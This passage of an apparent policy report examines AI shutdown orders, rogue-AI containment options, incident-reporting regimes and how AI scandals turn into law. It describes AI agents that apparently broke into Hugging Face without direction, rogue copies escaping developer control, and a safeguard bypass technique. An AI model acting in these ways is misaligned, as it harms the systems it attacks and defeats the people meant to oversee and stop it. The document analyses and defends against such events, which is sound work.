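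That argument is sound for ordinary use, because the largest models need more computing power than most people own, which makes cloud companies a chokepoint. But an emergency order targets the few users who would do serious harm, and they have the most reason to keep a private copy. Many of the best open-weight models also come from Chinese companies, which an American order doesn't bind. A government could make such a model much less common, but it would never know whether it had stopped every copy.

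A ban would also hurt defenders, because a company under attack may well want a model that no provider can refuse it or withdraw. Hugging Face had to switch from commercial hosted models to a Chinese model to read the logs of its own break-in.

### A copy outside its developer's control

A thief could take a model's weights, or an agent could copy them to computers that its developer doesn't control. Before anyone can stop such a copy, investigators have to work out that an AI system is causing the trouble and find where it is running.

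RAND, an American research organisation, explored this problem in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, described in *Infinite Potential*. Participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Over four runs, attribution emerged as a key need because the international response depended on it. The players learned that uncontrolled agents were responsible only after about a week of game time. A president who suspects China of an attack is unlikely to ask it to switch off servers in Shanghai.

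Once investigators know where a copy is running, the computers' owner can shut them down, network operators can block their traffic, and a foreign government can order both on its own territory. But Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They also found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology is a little more hopeful in *AI Loss of Control Risk* because it expects loss of control to emerge gradually, which would leave some time to notice.

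*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice if the search failed. It assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens the government's survival or people's well-being on a vast scale.

The most drastic option for stopping an AI is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power grids on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, and data centres may be particularly well shielded. The damage to power grids could hurt people more than it hurt the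 AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but it may not be possible. One method requires control of nearly all the largest network operators at once, and most of them are probably outside the United States. Another targets the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. This is more practical because nine of the twelve organisations that run the directory's root servers have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But local copies would keep the directory working for about a day, and Vermeer doubts that a capable AI would need it at all.

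Cutting the internet's physical connections would be a huge task because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables in operation or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic without stopping it. Financial systems, traffic control and public safety rely on the same connections. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

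Vermeer's third option is to build AI tools that crowd a rogue AI out of the computers it uses, or that find and delete it. He considers these more likely to work, but they remain speculative. A tool independent enough to defeat a rogue AI might itself be hard to control.

He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that prevention and planning with other countries matter more. His scenario leaves out local measures, so it has little bearing on an AI system in a known building. He thinks cutting power to a data centre or a region would probably be better than a nuclear pulse in that case.

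### A three-phase incident regime

RAND's studies recommend making plans before an emergency. Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, proposes such a plan for the United States in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). The plan sets out legal duties in three phases.

In the preparatory phase, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, such as by helping a novice attack a power grid. An incident would be any event, including a near miss, that weakens a claim in the case. Engineers would compare the event with claims already written down, which is easier than judging in the middle of a crisis whether it "could plausibly" lead to disaster, as the OECD's definition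 requires. But a developer could limit what it has to report by claiming as little as possible, so Ortega suggests that a government body could review each case before release.

In the rapid response phase, the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency would coordinate containment where necessary. Ortega takes the deadline from other dangerous industries. American laboratories must report an organism that escapes containment within 24 hours, and nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity. Some governments have also contained disasters quickly. On 11 September 2001, US aviation authorities closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. The partial evacuation around the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 took about 56 hours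 to begin.

In the third phase, which Ortega calls hardening defences, the agency would investigate the cause, with access to the developer's records and the model. It could then require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. American nuclear regulators used similar powers after Three Mile Island, when they stationed at least two inspectors at every plant.

In Ortega's example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid company. The developer calls the agency six hours after discovering this and blocks the criminal's access, and the agency warns the grid company. Twenty days later, investigators start looking for the cause and find a new trick that got past the model's safeguards. The agency then makes all developers test for it before release.

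Much of the containment in this example consists of protecting the target, which works wherever the model is running, so it also helps against downloaded and stolen copies. Ortega leaves open-weight models for later research. A larger gap is that the regime covers only models in public use, so it would have missed most of the 2026 intrusions, which happened during testing. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write national security cases for internal use too.

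### The cost of dependence

The more people rely on a model, the more reluctant a government will be to switch it off. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people when the order arrived. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Al Carns, a British member of parliament, as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. CX Today's *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* reports that many organisations are building such models directly into customer service. One researcher told CX Today that necessary services could stop "at the whim of the American government", without notice or a right of appeal.

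These are warnings rather than measured losses, and the June shutdown probably caused little disruption. Fable had been public for three days, so few organisations could have built much around it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had used for two years would be far more disruptive.

Most people who use AI at work still rely on it lightly enough to cope if a shutdown order took it away. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey, and Gallup found that 16 per cent of employees use it daily. Some organisations depend on it more than these averages suggest, and a few hospitals or banks among them could be enough to make a minister hesitate to order a shutdown.

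A government has less reason to hold back from shutting down a model when the people who depend on it live abroad. The European Union relies on other countries for more than 80 per cent of its technology and 70 per cent of its cloud computing, according to EU figures that Nolan cites. An American official loses few votes when a European hospital loses access. The United States may lose influence, though, because allies who fear another cut-off have more reason to buy or build models that Washington can't switch off. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) called the episode a wake-up call and urged European states to make technological dependence a priority.

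Any such move will be slow. In a survey that Fortune (2026) cites, 46 per cent of British organisations said that geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, but 43 per cent still put cost and performance ahead of such concerns. Europe also has few alternatives, since the models of Mistral, its best-known AI company, trail the American ones. Just before the shutdown, the European Commission proposed tripling the EU's data centre capacity over five to seven years.

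Governments can make a shutdown less disruptive by ensuring that users have a fallback, such as the earlier model versions that the AI Kill Switch Act mentions. Anthropic already does something similar on a small scale. When Fable's safeguards block a request, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. A fallback wouldn't help if the older model had the same flaw. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of economies that rely on AI agents, and argues that national AI strategies should be built around resilience. A hospital that can work for a week without its usual model is also better prepared for an ordinary outage.

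### What an incident can change

An incident can persuade governments and developers to fund better shutdown controls. In June, Anthropic could only cut off everyone or no one, because it had never built a way to suspend access by nationality. Developers could build narrower controls in advance to disable a single ability, suspend a group of customers or stop all internal agents. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that such circuit-breakers can be put in place now with little political difficulty. He proposes containing an AI system first and neutralising it afterwards.

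Drills cost even less. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers set clear rules for escalating an incident and practise them regularly, and that governments coordinate better across borders. China may be more ready for this than its rivals assume. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) points out that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. This suggests that foreign officials would find a counterpart to call, though it doesn't prove that anyone has rehearsed the plan.

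The June shutdown led to some hardening that no law required. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also refuses more harmless requests. The company also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. The scale would rate how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Governments have no agreed standard for when a bypass justifies intervention, so the scale could make the next order easier to predict.

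Even after an incident, governments cannot recall weights that a developer has already published. Gruetzemacher separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible, and recommends investing immediately in making society harder to attack for the impossible ones. The same approach suits a dangerous open-weight model. After an incident, governments can help hospitals and power companies repair their defences, and they can restrict the next model before its developer releases it. They needed to decide whether to restrict the model that caused the incident before its weights were published, when they had no incident to cite.

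## How public attention becomes law

A government that already has the right powers can order a shutdown in an afternoon, but creating new powers by law takes months or years, and the public has to stay interested until the law passes. News coverage usually comes first. Politicians use polls to judge whether voters care, hearings put witnesses and executives on record, and legislators introduce bills or amend ones already under consideration. After a bill passes, the law enters into force when it becomes legally valid and applies from the day people have to obey it. In the EU, those dates can be months apart.

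### The issue-attention cycle

The American economist Anthony Downs described how public interest rises and fades in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

1. Experts and interest groups may be alarmed, but the public hasn't noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this stage than later.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which also expects a quick solution.
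3. People gradually realise that a solution would cost a lot and that large groups would have to give something up.
4. Interest declines as people get discouraged, feel threatened or grow bored. Another issue is usually entering its second stage by then.
5. The issue stays in the background and occasionally revives. The agencies and programmes that governments created at the peak mostly survive.

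Downs expected only some problems to follow this course. They tend to hurt a minority, usually less than 15 per cent of the population, and to arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few. They are also unexciting, or have become so. By this standard, concern about runaway AI agents looks likely to fade. The agents have directly harmed few people, and the companies that build them have many satisfied customers. The subject is still exciting, but later break-ins will probably get less coverage than the first.

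Downs relied on his own impressions of American politics. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea on 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation, merger or abolition of an agency. Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade for these changes, and the peak came either when public concern was highest or just afterwards. In environmental policy, two-thirds of the changes came in the 1970s and early 1980s.

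After its peak, activity rarely fell back to its old level. In five areas, including defence, welfare and transport, it was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before. Part of that rise may reflect the growth of the federal government, and housing, which peaked in the 1940s, showed no such increase. Peters and Hogwood concede that a reorganisation can leave policy unchanged, but their data support Downs's claim that a burst of attention has lasting effects. Britain's AI safety institute, created in response to the attention that followed ChatGPT, was still testing models in 2026.

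Downs left it unclear whether people discover the costs before or after the government acts. The order matters because a law passed while the public is still alarmed creates an agency whose staff and clients will defend it later, but a bill still in committee when the costs become clear has no such defenders.

### Which disasters led to laws

*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* spill did visible damage, and public outrage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results. Its effects were intangible, and politicians were already sharply divided over nuclear power.

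Public attention to the Exxon Valdez oil spill did lead to legislation, but the Oil Pollution Act still took about 17 months to become law, from March 1989 to August 1990.

The AI break-ins of 2026 resemble Three Mile Island because an agent that reads stored passwords leaves no visible damage. They resemble the oil spill because AI safety had not yet become a partisan issue in Congress, where both July bills had Republican and Democratic sponsors. If Birkland's contrast between the two earlier cases also applies to AI, legislators have a better chance of passing a law while the issue remains bipartisan.

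The size of the harm seems to matter less than one might expect. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports that Simon MacDougall, a privacy strategist, told a conference in Dublin in June 2026 that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation". He put more weight on timing, public pressure, media reaction and the combination of several shocks. On the same panel, Gill Whitehead, a visiting fellow at Oxford, pointed to society's very low tolerance for harm to children. Two of the clearest cases in which an AI scandal produced a law support Whitehead's point.

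### The Grok scandal

In late December 2025 xAI added an image-editing feature to its chatbot Grok. Within days people on the social network X were using it to make realistic sexualised images of real women and girls. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) cites an estimate of at least 6,700 such images over 5 and 6 January. Gomez and colleagues give the same number per hour, so the two accounts differ more than twentyfold and the true total is uncertain.

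Governments first used their existing powers. India's IT ministry sent X a formal notice on 2 January asking for a report within 72 hours. On the weekend of 10 January, Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation of X on Monday 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). On 14 January, xAI said it had restricted image editing and was blocking users from generating pictures of people in revealing clothing wherever that was illegal.

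Malaysia restored access the same month. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, and Paris prosecutors raided X's office on 3 February (The Herald, *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes*, 2026). AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, found that users could still get around xAI's restrictions. But pressure under existing law had changed the product within about three weeks, long before anyone passed a new law.

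### How the EU ban passed

The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, on 19 November 2025. The package was meant to simplify the rules for companies and did not concern sexual deepfakes. When the scandal broke, the lead members of the European Parliament left a ban out of their first draft, but other political groups considered adding one, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*.

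Among the member states, France and Spain pushed for a ban, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole package unless it included one. The member states added the ban to their position on 10 March. The next day, the Commission confirmed in a letter that existing EU law did not prohibit AI systems that could make these images, and the main groups in Parliament agreed to include the ban.

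Parliament and the member states agreed on a text on 7 May. Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament passed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). Digital Policy Alert dates the member states' adoption to 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December. The response lag was about eleven months.

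The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. A company may still sell an image generator with adequate technical safeguards against such uses in the EU. People who use a system for these purposes also break the law.

This was an easy case for several reasons. The victims were identifiable people, including Sweden's deputy prime minister. The source of the images was also obvious because Grok posted them publicly from its own account, whereas Hugging Face needed ten days and a confession from OpenAI to learn whose agents had attacked it. Finally, the ban placed little burden on anyone with influence. Few voters or companies wanted to defend undressing apps, so legislators never reached what Downs describes as the stage of discovering painful costs.

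The response was probably fast mainly because an amending law, the Omnibus, was already under way. The AI Act had taken three years from proposal to adoption. Apps that undress people had existed for years before Grok, and the Commission had missed its August 2025 deadline for reviewing which AI practices to prohibit. The scandal gave legislators a reason to act, and the Omnibus allowed them to do so without starting a new law.

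The law that contains the ban also postpones the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament passed the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act: EP approves simplification measures*. Some of those 423 members wanted the ban, some wanted the delay and some wanted both, so the vote is weak evidence of how many would have supported the ban alone.

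On the day the EU's ban on AI undressing sites began to apply, nine of the ten most-visited ones were still accessible in Germany and Italy. Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, report that these sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The two journalists tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of an invented person. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Because the law protects real people, this test can't prove that a site broke it. But the sites' main safeguard seems to be a box users tick to confirm that they have consent, which probably wouldn't stop anyone.

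Some countries weren't ready to enforce the ban. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns about Belgium, Austria and Croatia. Belgium's parliament still hadn't voted on the bill that would let a regulator act. At least two of the nudification sites said they used Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model that no regulator can recall.

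The companies between the app makers and their users are easier to reach. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep sexualised deepfake apps off their platforms, according to Benton (2026), in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*. One day's evidence is far too little to call the ban a failure, but it shows that much work remains after a law passes.

### Chatbot laws after teenagers' deaths

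Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing his suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT. Raine's father later testified to Congress.

In 2025, California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing human relationship. Under California's SB 243, which has applied since 1 January 2026, operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine and have a procedure for users in a mental health crisis. For minors, they must also block sexual content and enforce regular breaks, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

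Other states followed with laws that share the same basic structure. Pluribus News' *Teen harms fuel wave of laws targeting AI companions* counts bills in 33 states and six new laws by mid-May 2026. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that by June, 11 states had laws on consumer chatbots and Hawaii's bill was awaiting the governor's signature. Once one state had written a text, others could copy most of it, which made up for having no bill in progress when Setzer died.

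Congress has been much slower. In October 2025 senators from both parties introduced a bill to bar companies from offering companion chatbots to minors, but the ABA Journal later reported that it had not reached the Senate floor. In late June 2026 the House passed a broader package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117. The package left out a duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Several senators called it "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, and in August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, some of which dealt with chatbots.

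This stalemate exists because the two chambers want different versions, even though hardly anyone in Congress opposes protecting children. Kingdon says such disagreement is one of the ordinary ways a policy window closes. A proposal to control frontier models would face the same difficulty and better-funded opponents.

The evidence of causation was weaker in the chatbot cases than in the Grok scandal. Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute told the Dublin conference that harm to children from chatbots is hard to spot and its cause hard to prove, partly because the conversations are private. State legislators acted anyway, and apparently found a bereaved parent with a transcript more persuasive than they would have found a study. Testimony from a company such as Hugging Face, whose servers an AI agent took over, is less moving.

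### The policy window of July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face got legislators' attention. In *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, Dempsey describes a "policy and regulatory whirlwind" of lawsuits, investigations, bills, pledges and task forces, and warns that much of it may achieve little.

Bills were easier to introduce than to pass. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the FRONTIER Act and dozens of other AI safety proposals had stalled by late September. Representative Ted Lieu had not found enough interest in his bill, which would require a kill switch. The chairman of the House committee responsible for much of this legislation expected no vote until 2027.

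It is still too early to call the window a failure, as a comparison of response lags suggests.

| Event | Measure | Lag | Bill already under way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exxon Valdez* spill, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, signed August 1990 | 17 months | Yes, after 14 years of deadlock |
| Death of Sewell Setzer III, February 2024 | California's SB 243, in effect January 2026 | About 23 months | No |
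| Grok images, January 2026 | EU ban, applying from December 2026 | 11 months | Yes, on another subject |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | No federal law by early December 2026 | More than 4 months so far | Yes, several drafts |

These cases were chosen because a law followed, so they don't show how often a scandal produces no law. Even these laws took most of a year or longer. A federal AI law signed at the end of 2027 would match the pace of the Oil Pollution Act.

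#### What polls can show

Public opinion appears to favour restrictions, though it is harder to show that the incidents changed it. The *New York Times* found that 61 per cent of likely voters opposed building the data centres that power AI. But people dislike data centres for reasons such as higher electricity bills and water use, and a respondent could oppose them without having heard of Hugging Face. The poll that Hashim and colleagues cite, in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown, is more relevant, but a single poll can't show whether opinion changed.

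A pollster could detect an effect only by asking the same question of similar samples before and after 21 July. Likely voters differ from adults in general, so a June poll of one group and an August poll of the other could show a shift that never happened. Wording matters just as much, because more people will agree that AI worries them than will support a particular law once they hear what it might cost, and only the answer about the law helps a legislator decide how to vote.

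#### President Trump and the White House

By late September President Trump had called the safety risks of AI a "hoax", and he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control the technology. Yet within weeks his administration released its accord with the AI industry and demanded immediate incident reports.

The two positions are more compatible than they look. An accord and a demand need no votes in Congress, and the president can drop either at any time. They let the administration respond to bad news without accepting the general argument for regulation. They also suggest that a president's public scorn does not reliably predict what officials will do after an embarrassing incident. A statute would bind both Trump's administration and the next one, and by early December he had said nothing that committed him to signing one.

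#### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and take control in January 2027. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on AI, mostly on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide votes in the election outside some local races and ballot measures. The clearest local results were on data centres, which voters opposed in nearly all of 41 measures, by CNBC's count. Again, the complaints were about bills, water and air pollution.

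The elections may still do more for AI legislation than the incidents did. Transformer also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups favouring safety did well, and it considers strong legislation much more likely as a result. A change of government can open a policy window whether or not voters had the issue in mind. New committee chairs can schedule votes that their predecessors put off. Any bill that passes will still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

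### Action without new laws

State attorneys general moved faster than any legislature. On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI identified its models, 15 attorneys general asked the company to preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident. They said OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 20 August. California's announced an investigation in early September and issued a subpoena on 30 September, according to Dempsey.

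The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began its own investigation that summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

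The FTC is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. That power suits a case where a company promised customers a level of safety it knew it didn't have, but is harder to apply to a break-in at another company, because the agency would have to show that the company it is investigating misled consumers or caused them substantial injury. The FTC's subpoenas may matter more for what they uncover than for any penalty. Investigators can demand internal messages that OpenAI and Anthropic left out of their published reports, and legislators could use the findings to draft a law.

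On 12 November a group of non-profits, including the American consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*.

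A judge would have to use a general business law to halt an entire field of research, and most judges would probably rather leave that decision to Congress. Still, the argument from the executives' own warnings is awkward for the companies. An executive who repeats the warnings helps the plaintiffs, while one who withdraws them has to explain why the company published them. If the case survives long enough for the plaintiffs to obtain documents, it could keep the issue in the news well after coverage of the break-ins has ended.

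### How long attention lasts

By early December the issue had held politicians' attention for about four and a half months. New disclosures kept reviving it for most of that time, the last on 9 October. Downs's cycle describes what happens when the dramatic events stop, so the eight weeks after 9 October are a better test of it than the whole period.

Policymakers and campaigners stayed interested through those weeks. The nonprofits filed their suit, California published its recommendations, and members of the House released the outline of the SAFE AI Act. But all of this takes time to prepare, and some of it reflects decisions people made when the news was fresh, so public interest could already have been falling.

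Researchers could measure the decline in attention by counting mentions in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times*, as DeLeo and colleagues did for disease. For AI, they should count stories about systems escaping control and exclude general news about the industry, which would hide a fall. They would calculate those stories' share of all coverage each week, subtract the average share before July, and measure how long the excess takes to halve. The same calculation for the *Congressional Record* would show whether legislators lose interest sooner than journalists.

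Polls would add a check on both. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and because respondents supply their own answer, the question measures whether AI comes to mind unprompted. People can keep supporting an AI kill switch for years after they stop thinking about it, and politicians can usually ignore that kind of support.

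## Why some shocks lead to restraint and others to faster development

An AI incident could lead to either restraint or faster development, because people who are alarmed by a technology may want less of it or may want their own country to have more. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik 1, on 4 October 1957, much of the American public feared that a larger satellite could carry nuclear warheads. Within a year Congress had put large sums into education through the National Defense Education Act, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. The *Exxon Valdez* spill also alarmed Americans, but it led to stricter rules for the oil industry.

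### Eight criteria for a successful warning shot

In 2026 a group of researchers who favour an immediate halt to frontier AI development proposed eight criteria for predicting whether a warning shot will lead to effective restraint:

- **Likely:** the event is plausible, given what AI can do.
- **Timely:** it happens while governments can still prevent something worse.
- **Visceral:** people notice it, and it makes an impression.
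- **Sudden:** people feel its effects over a short period, before they can get used to them.
- **Unexpected:** it surprises people enough to make them reconsider their beliefs.
- **Attributed to AI:** people believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
- **Backlash:** it turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more.
- **Response available:** well-placed advocates have a credible policy ready.

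Birkland's definition of a focusing event overlaps with several of these criteria but has no equivalent of backlash, because it concerns whether an event gets attention, not which policy follows. The researchers graded several kinds of event on the first seven criteria. They left out the eighth because whether a policy is ready depends little on the kind of event.

A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and unexpected. It might not be timely, since a severe pandemic could exhaust governments while AI development continued. Attribution would be a bigger problem. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and investigators of an engineered virus would also have to show that AI had made a real difference. The developer's records might prove it, unless the company had deleted them or the attacker had divided the work among several models.

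Such a pandemic would probably also fail to provoke a backlash against AI, because doctors and governments would use AI to fight it. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, describes a scenario in which AI companies respond to a terrorist's bioweapon by demanding freedom to rush ahead with a better pandemic-defence AI.

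Military uses of AI are less likely to produce a shock that leads to restraint. About 80,000 American personnel use the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data with AI models to find targets. Adding language models reportedly made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Much of this is classified, and it was introduced gradually over several years, so no single moment shocked the public. Armed robots confronting a crowd would be shocking, but people might blame the police or the manufacturer rather than the AI developers. Soldiers and their families may also welcome the technology. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30 per cent.

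An AI-assisted cyberattack on critical infrastructure meets these criteria better. It would be visceral if it disrupted daily life, as the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack did when the company stopped pumping fuel and drivers in the southeastern United States queued for petrol. By contrast, a 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians lasted only a few hours and made little impression outside the security profession. Investigators could probably establish AI's role fairly easily. But people have expected such attacks for years, so only an unusually severe one would surprise them, and governments would probably respond by buying AI for defence.

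Backlash fails so often because in all these cases a person or a state uses AI as a tool, which gives the public someone else to blame and shows everyone how useful AI is. The grades also reflect a preference for restraint. A response counts as effective only if it restrains AI development, so a government that responded to a pandemic by building excellent defences against the next one would still get a failing grade.

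### The criteria applied to Hugging Face

No one directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so there was no terrorist or foreign government to blame. That should make the incident a better warning shot than most of the cases above.

| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Pass | It happened, and other developers then disclosed similar intrusions |
| Timely | Uncertain | OpenAI could still deactivate the prototype involved, but nobody knows whether enough time remains to pass laws |
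| Visceral | Uncertain | The story horrified many people who heard it, but it did no visible damage and many people missed it |
| Sudden | Pass | The public learned of the attack and then of the culprit within a week |
| Unexpected | Pass | OpenAI itself called the incident "unprecedented" |
| Attributed to AI | Pass | OpenAI named its own models |
| Backlash | Uncertain | Calls for restraint followed, but so did calls for more AI in cyber defence |
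| Response available | Pass for national laws, fail for a treaty | Two bills were ready within two days, but no agreed treaty text existed |

The uncertain grade for "visceral" is based partly on focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of message testing with conservative and liberal men and women. The first script, in late July, supported its claims about catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script, in August, told the story of the Hugging Face break-in instead. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and warnings about future dangers no longer struck them as fearmongering.

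The second script also made other changes, such as admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction, so the break-in may not explain the whole effect. In the first round, participants already supported all six policies that Engagious tested, including a kill switch and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The break-in seems to have changed what people believed about future AI more than which rules they would accept.

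National polls give a similar impression. In May, before the break-in, 71 per cent of Americans already told YouGov that AI was progressing too quickly (Çelebi, 2026, *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*). In early October, after most of the disclosures, the figure was again 71 per cent (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). The October poll covers registered voters, so the two samples may not match exactly, but a large shift in opinion would probably still show.

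The incidents could still have made people feel more strongly. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. Much else happened in those two years, including job losses and fights over data centres, so the rise can't be attributed to one summer's events.

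Support for a slowdown also depends on how the question is worded. In two September polls that Hendrix compares, 77 per cent told Quinnipiac University that companies should stop or slow down, but only 55 per cent told CBS News and YouGov the same. Quinnipiac asked about stopping or slowing "until their safety can be evaluated", which gives a reason for the delay and implies that it will end.

### Who governs, and what voters reward

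The response to a shock can depend on which party governs, as American gun laws show. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) used 25 years of state legislation to compare states after a mass shooting with states that had none. A shooting led to about 15 per cent more gun bills over the following year. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled. The paper found no significant effect on the laws that Democratic legislatures passed.

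*Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf 2021) found that mass shootings reduced the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the counties where they occurred. State legislators answer to many other counties, so this doesn't prove that loosening gun laws hurt them politically. But it suggests that they were acting on views they already held. Supporters of looser gun laws argue that an armed citizen can stop an attacker, which is close to the argument that a company needs powerful AI to stop a hacker who has it.

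AI doesn't yet divide the parties as guns do. In three of the four polls for which Hendrix gives party figures, most Republicans and most Democrats thought AI was moving too fast. The exception was the CBS poll, in which 41 per cent of Republicans and 68 per cent of Democrats wanted companies to slow down or stop. Democrats also used President Trump's resistance to regulation against Republicans in the midterm campaign. If slowing AI becomes a Democratic cause, a Republican legislature might respond to the next incident by loosening the rules.

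A government of either party also has to choose between repairing damage and preventing it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes for president in American counties from 1988 to 2004. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings, so their results show whether a county that received unusually large amounts of disaster money also gave the president's party unusually strong support.

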